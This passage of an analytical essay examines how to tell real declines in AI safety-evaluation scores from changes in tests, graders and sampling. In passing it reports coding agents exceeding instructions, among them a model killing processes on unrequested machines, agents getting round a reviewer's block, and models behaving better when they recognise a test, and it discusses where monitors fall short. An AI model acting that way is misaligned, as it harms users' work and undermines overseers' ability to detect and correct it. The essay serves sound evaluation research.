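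OpenAI accepted the rise in sexual content. It called the relative increase notable but said the absolute rate was still low, the model met its safety bar in this area, and the overall risk profile had not materially changed. These are reasonable grounds for releasing one model, but the card gives no figure for the bar. Without one, the rate could rise by another 40% in a later release and be accepted for the same reasons. Five successive increases of 40% would take the rate from 0.05% to 0.27%.

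Detecting a change in rates this low takes very large samples. A rise from 0.05% to 0.07% is significant at the 0.1 level only with roughly 80,000 conversations per model. The replay also adds error. When OpenAI compared simulated GPT-5.5 answers with the model's actual answers, the rates typically differed by a factor of 1.2, and by more in rare categories.

The simulated rates aren't a consistent series across cards either. For harassment, the estimates were about 0.047% for GPT-5.4, 0.056% for GPT-5.5 and 0.009% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI changed its simulation so much for GPT-5.6 Sol that it considered the earlier estimates not comparable, so the roughly sixfold drop from GPT-5.5 doesn't show that the model improved.

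### Coding agents that exceed their instructions

OpenAI runs a similar simulation on its employees' use of coding agents, which can edit files and run commands. A monitor grades misaligned behaviour on a scale from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. In one real case, GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't find three virtual machines that the user had told it to delete, so it picked three others and killed the processes running on them.

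The cards describe two steps down and then one up:

- In April, OpenAI estimated that GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in several categories, nearly all of it at low severity. The level 3 rate was 0.01% for both.
- In July, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol took level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, and noted that absolute rates remained low.
- In September, OpenAI reported that Astra received about 53% fewer flags at level 3 or above than GPT-5.6 Sol.

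The September result is a large improvement on the previous release, but it doesn't show that Astra is better than GPT-5.5. Astra is better only if GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was less than about 2.1 times GPT-5.5's. We can't determine this by comparing figures from separate cards, because OpenAI warned in July that its severity levels were not directly comparable with earlier ones.

OpenAI published enough data on GPT-6 Sol to run a statistical test. On 50,319 matched tasks, the model received 42 flags at level 3 or above, compared with 66 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If no task drew a flag for both models, the exact two-sided p-value is about 0.03, and any overlap would make it smaller. GPT-6 Sol also more often showed signs of recognising that it was being tested, in 4.8% of tasks compared with 2.6%. When OpenAI left out tasks in which any of three models showed such signs, GPT-6 Sol still had about 37% fewer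 flags.

### Margins of error and fixed limits

Anthropic has also compared a new release with the previous one, as it did with Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Margins of error like the one in its Claude Opus 4.1 card help readers check such comparisons. If both rates have margins, readers can approximately test the difference even if the developer doesn't disclose the number of prompts.

The effect of a fixed limit, like the 15% in Promptfoo's sample script, depends on how hard the prompts are. That limit would have blocked every OpenAI reasoning model from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6 Sol except GPT-5.2 on the gore test, but passed all five on the erotic image test, where the failure rate never exceeded 1.4%.

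## Checking whether an apparent decline is real

In April 2026, OpenAI scored GPT-5.5 at 0.846 on its gore test, slightly better than GPT-5.4's 0.831. In July, it scored GPT-5.5 at 0.800 and left GPT-5.4 at 0.831, so a small improvement became a small decline without a new release. Significance tests account for chance variation but not for changes in how the developer measures.

### One model, two sets of scores

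Scores other than gore also moved. The table gives GPT-5.5's scores from both cards. The last three rows cover long simulated conversations and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email.

| Test | GPT-5.4, both cards | GPT-5.5, April | GPT-5.5, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 0.971 | 0.979 | 0.940 |
| Self-harm | 0.987 | 0.959 | 0.917 |
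| Gore | 0.831 | 0.846 | 0.800 |
| Hate | 0.943 | 0.868 | 1.000 |
| Mental health conversations | 0.985 | 0.981 | 0.820 |
| Self-harm conversations | 0.977 | 0.937 | 0.868 |
| Prompt injection | 0.998 | 0.963 | 1.000 |

OpenAI lists several possible reasons for such differences without saying which applies here. It tests the latest versions of older models, so GPT-5.5 may have changed after its launch. Policies, graders and datasets also change, and scores vary from run to run. Chance could easily explain the gore scores. If the set has 65 prompts, GPT-5.5 passed 55 in April and 52 in July, and GPT-5.4 passed 54. Chance is much less likely to explain why the failure rate on the mental health conversations rose from 1.9% to 18%.

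The older models' scores suggest, but do not prove, that the procedure changed. Sixteen tests of disallowed content, long conversations and prompt injection appear in both cards. All 48 scores for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 on these tests are the same in both cards to three decimal places, but 14 of GPT-5.5's 16 scores changed. OpenAI probably re-ran the tests on GPT-5.5 and copied the older models' scores.

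The "hate" row is the best evidence for this. In July, OpenAI merged its hate and harassment tests into one. GPT-5.1 had scored 0.808 on hate and 0.706 on harassment, so its merged score should probably lie between the two, but the July card still lists 0.808. The other two older models' hate scores are also unchanged. GPT-5.5 went from 0.868 on hate and 0.822 on harassment to a merged score of 1.000, which merging alone could hardly produce. Its apparent improvement over GPT-5.4 is therefore probably based on scores from two different tests.

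Something similar seems to have happened one card earlier. Between March and April, GPT-5.4's scores stayed the same while many of those for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 changed. In March, OpenAI reported a statistically significant improvement on nonviolent illicit behaviour, from GPT-5.2's 0.923 to GPT-5.4's 1.000. In April it gave GPT-5.2 a score of 0.993, which leaves almost no improvement. On sexual content involving minors, GPT-5.2's score fell from 0.991 to 0.948, so GPT-5.4's 0.966 was a decline in March but an improvement in April.

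The March gore scores for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, 0.855 and 0.909, match whole numbers of passes out of 55 prompts but not out of 65. GPT-5.4's score fits 65 prompts but not 55, so OpenAI may have added ten prompts before testing GPT-5.4 and only later rerun the older models on the larger set.

These revisions weaken two of the declines in the July card. On self-harm conversations, GPT-5.5 was 10.9 points worse than GPT-5.4 in July but only 4.0 points worse in April. The four small declines on erotic image requests start from a GPT-5.1 score of 0.999, but its March score was 0.993, which would mean the failure rate doubles by GPT-5.6 Sol instead of rising more than tenfold. The later score of 0.999 is probably the better one, if OpenAI measured it in the same way as GPT-5.4's, but the revision is almost half as large as the whole decline.

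### What moves a score when the model stays the same

A safety score can fall because the grader penalises behaviour that the policy allows. OpenAI looked into GPT-5.5's low "hate" score in April and found that it came from requests to translate text containing disallowed content, which don't violate the company's policies. GPT-5.4 had scored higher, perhaps because it refused more of these translations. If so, GPT-5.5 behaved differently but was no less safe.

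A grader error and a real decline can also occur together, as they did in GPT-5.2 Instant's lower score for resisting jailbreaks. Promptfoo's *GPT-5.2 Initial Trust and Safety Assessment* quotes scores of 0.976 for GPT-5.1 Instant and 0.878 for GPT-5.2 Instant, which means the failure rate rose fivefold. OpenAI didn't say how many of these failures were grader errors, so the size of the real decline is unknown.

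Developers tend to investigate bad scores more than good ones. This biases a series of scores, because they find the safe answers that a grader wrongly flagged but not the harmful answers it missed.

Changing the set of prompts can also raise or lower a score. OpenAI adapted the jailbreak test from StrongReject, an academic benchmark, and removed examples that all its models handled safely. If a model fails on 20 of 1,000 prompts and the developer removes 600 easy ones, the failure rate rises from 2% to 5% without any change in the model.

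A new scoring rule can change the order of the releases. In April, OpenAI began adjusting scores on HealthBench, a test of health advice, for the length of the answers. Among the five models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, GPT-5.1 had the highest score before the adjustment (64.2) and the lowest after it (50.9), because its answers were long. OpenAI recalculated the older models' scores under the new rule, which kept the series comparable.

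Evaluation settings can also affect scores. OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's HealthBench scores 19 days after publishing them because it had misconfigured the evaluation. In a test of whether coding agents overwrite users' work, OpenAI stopped relying on extra cautionary instructions with GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower than GPT-5.5 at avoiding overwrites (0.83 compared with 0.88), but it is unclear from the system card whether GPT-5.5 still had those instructions.

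Finally, the software and hardware that run a model can go wrong. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. One sent some requests to servers configured for much longer inputs, affecting 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first and 16% in the worst hour. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, and the third could make the model drop its most probable next word.

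Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company also said it had relied too much on noisy evaluations. The report covers answer quality and gives no safety scores, but a safety test could easily miss such a fault. If a fault doubled a 5% failure rate on 16% of requests, the overall rate would rise by 0.8 percentage points to 5.8%, and that rise is smaller than the standard error of a 500-prompt run. An evaluation on separate servers might not encounter the fault. Anthropic planned to run evaluations continuously on the systems that serve its users.

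### What can hide a decline

A test is saturated when nearly every release scores close to the maximum. It can still detect a sudden collapse, but not a decline limited to attacks harder than those in the test. In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi argued that GPT-5.4's 99.8% on prompt injection was too high for a realistic test, and took GPT-5.5's 96.3% as a regression. Three months later, OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 100%. In September, OpenAI retired this test and a related one because recent models had saturated them.

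OpenAI said in March that the prompt injection test came from the same data as its training examples, so the test also couldn't show how a model would handle new attacks. Exposure in training can inflate scores a great deal. GPT-6 Sol scored 81.7% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit known software flaws, but 5.5% on a version with flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. The new flaws may also be harder, and ExploitBench measures hacking ability, not safety. But a safety score inflated in the same way could hide a large decline.

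Old attacks can make a new model look safer than it is, even if the developer never trained on them. For example, attacks made for Gemma 2 rarely worked on Gemma 3, but new ones worked well. OpenAI now reports results from both a fixed set of jailbreaks and attackers that adapt to the model's answers.

A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. OpenAI reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found signs of recognition in the written reasoning of 41.1% of Astra's samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. If both models misbehaved only when they didn't recognise the test, the rate of misbehaviour on unrecognised tests could rise from 5% for GPT-5.5 to 6.1% for Astra while the overall measured rate stayed at 3.6%. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment.

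One check is to leave out the tasks on which a model shows signs of recognising that it is being tested. In OpenAI's simulation of coding work, Astra showed such signs on 9.6% of tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol on 2.8%. Without those tasks, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This makes test recognition a less likely explanation for the improvement, but a model can recognise a test without writing that down. OpenAI also found that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did, so the check may become less reliable over time.

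A model can also score worse when it recognizes a test, because it may take less care in an environment that seems artificial than it would in real work.

### Keeping the series comparable

A bridging run re-tests an older release with the current prompts, grader and settings. It splits an apparent change into two parts:

new release, new test − old release, old test
= (old release, new test − old release, old test) + (new release − old release, both on the new test).

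An apparent decline can be split into the effect of the new test and the difference between the releases. GPT-5.5's July scores allow a rough estimate of each. GPT-5.6 Sol's gore score of 0.708 is 13.8 points below GPT-5.5's April score of 0.846. GPT-5.5's own score fell by 4.6 points between the April and July cards, which leaves 9.2 points for the difference between the models. A stricter comparison would use a frozen copy of GPT-5.5, because the latest version may differ from the one at launch.

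In September, OpenAI updated five alignment tests and re-ran GPT-5.6 Sol on them. In one test, an automatic reviewer blocks a command and the evaluator checks whether the model tries to get round the block. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 5% of runs on the original test and 7.3% on the updated one. In another, its rate of attacking an unauthorised target was 55.4% on the original test and 59.6% on the updated one. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna tried to get round the block in 4.3% of runs on the updated test. Comparing that with Sol's original figure would make Luna look only slightly better, but the gap on the updated test is 3 points.

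Bridging, or rerunning an older release on the new test, requires an extra evaluation for each release, and the developer has to keep the old release working. Outside auditors can't rerun a model once its provider withdraws it. A bridge can also mislead if the new grader makes different errors on the newest release than on older ones, so bridging at least two older releases is worthwhile to see whether the new test affects their scores equally.

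When a developer replaces a test, it can run some releases on both versions. Before launching GPT-5.4, OpenAI replaced its StrongReject test with one in which an attacker adapts over several messages. It also ran GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 on the new test, which showed a large improvement from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 and a smaller one from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. GPT-5.2 had also scored better than GPT-5.1 on the old test. But OpenAI didn't publish a score for GPT-5.4 on the old test, so a new weakness to familiar jailbreaks could have gone unnoticed.

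A developer can also keep one set of prompts fixed and regularly replace another. The fixed set keeps scores comparable, and the refreshed set brings in new attacks. The combination helps to narrow down the cause of a change:

| Fixed set | Refreshed set | Likely explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Worse | Worse | A real decline, or a grader or setting that affects both |
| Same | Worse | Weakness to new attacks, or harder prompts |
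| Better | Same | Training on prompts like those in the fixed set |
| Worse | Same | Weakness to older attacks, or chance |

Running the previous release on the refreshed set shows whether the new prompts are harder. Most of the work is in writing new attacks, which are no longer new to the model once the developer trains on them.

To check the grader, people label a random sample of answers from each release, including answers that the grader passed. With the true and false positive rates from this sample, the evaluator can estimate the true failure rate:

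true rate = (score − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Suppose a grader flags 6% of the old release's answers as harmful and 8% of the new one's. If it catches 90% of harmful answers from both releases but wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers from the old release and 4% from the new one, the true rates of harmful answers are about 4.5% and 4.7%. Nearly all of the apparent decline came from the grader's higher false positive rate on the new release. Estimating a 2% false positive rate to within one percentage point takes about 750 labelled harmless answers per release, and the human labels can also be wrong.

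Smaller samples are less conclusive. OpenAI tested the monitor for its coding agents on 21 real transcripts that people had rated as severity level 3. The monitor classified each transcript ten times and gave the right level or higher 97.6% of the time, compared with 69% on 63 borderline transcripts. Even if it had caught all 21 every time, a true miss rate of 13% would still be plausible. These transcripts also can't be used to measure how often the monitor flags harmless behaviour.

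### From alarm to decision

Suppose a release scores 8% on 500 attack prompts, the previous release scored 5%, and the step test raises an alarm. The evaluator first runs the new release on fresh prompts from the same source. This takes one more run and checks whether the high score came from bad luck or an unusually difficult set of prompts. If the new release fails on 77 of 1,000 fresh prompts (7.7%), luck is an unlikely explanation. A lower score would not fully rule out a decline, because the repeat run can miss a real one. The repeat run also cannot detect a faulty grader, which would make the same mistakes again.

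The next step is the bridging run, in which the previous release answers the same 1,000 prompts under the same grader and settings. Suppose the previous release fails on 59 of them. The rise in the failure rate is then 1.8 points instead of 3, and the results are paired by prompt. If 36 prompts newly fail and 18 have become safe, the one-sided p-value is about 0.01. This check requires another run, and its result can still be misleading if the grader treats the two releases differently.

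The evaluator then compares the 95% upper bound on the rise with the margin. The bound is about 3.0 points, so the release doesn't pass with a margin of 2 points, even though the measured rise is within it. The evaluator should also run several earlier releases on the same prompts, since the previous release may already be part of a slow decline. If the release before the previous one fails on 4.1% of prompts, the total rise is 3.6 points. Each additional release requires another run, and each comparison adds a chance of a false alarm. This step may also miss a serious decline in one category if the overall failure rate barely changes.

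After that, someone reads both releases' answers to the 54 prompts whose outcome changed, ideally without knowing which release wrote them. If 12 of the 36 new failures turn out to be acceptable translations and the other labels are correct, 24 prompts got worse and 18 improved. The p-value rises to about 0.22, and most of the evidence for a decline disappears. The reader must check changes in both directions, because correcting only the new failures would favour the new release. Reading the 108 answers might take a day. This check can't reveal harmful answers that the grader missed in both releases.

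Reading the failures can also reveal their cause, as in OpenAI's analysis of GPT-5.5 as a coding agent. OpenAI took the beginnings of real coding sessions and had both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 continue each one, so the two models faced the same situations. Another model simulated the responses of outside tools.

To trace GPT-5.5's slightly higher rate of misalignment, OpenAI grouped the flagged sessions by the user's situation and the model's harmful action. GPT-5.5 was significantly more likely to treat existing work as its own, ignore users' limits on what code it could change, and take action when the user had only asked a question. This breakdown shows the developer what to fix more clearly than an overall score would. But the analysis didn't identify what in the training caused the behaviour, the groups left out 13.6% of the flags after human review, and testing many groups can produce false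 alarms.

The next check is whether an independent measure also shows the decline, preferably one with different prompts and a different grader. When OpenAI monitored real use of GPT-5.6 Sol inside the company, it found a rise in serious unwanted actions about as large as its simulation had estimated. This supports the simulation's result, although the two measures could share errors if they used similar automated monitors.

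Two tests can show a change in the same direction but of different sizes. In OpenAI's prompt injection test, the failure rate fell from 3.77% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% with Astra. In a test by Gray Swan, an outside company, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attacks would succeed fell from 27.0% to 8.5%. Both results point to a real improvement, but the outside test shows that a persistent attacker still has a fair chance of succeeding. Outside tests take time and money, and real use can be monitored only once people have the model. When two measures disagree, an apparent decline may still be real, because they may cover different behaviour.

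Finally, the developer weighs how serious the harm is. A 2-point rise in gory stories may be acceptable when a 0.1-point rise in useful help with biological weapons is not. This takes expert judgement, and automated severity grades can underrate new kinds of harm. When OpenAI removed the relevant category from its monitor's instructions, the monitor rated less than half of the level 3 cases at level 3, though it rated 95% at level 2 or above. Since OpenAI's reviewers mainly read cases at levels 3 and 4, they could miss many cases of an unfamiliar kind.

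Severity also determines how long the developer can wait. The developer can finish the other checks before acting if the harm is minor, but should hold back the release at the first alarm if the harm is severe, and run the checks in the meantime.
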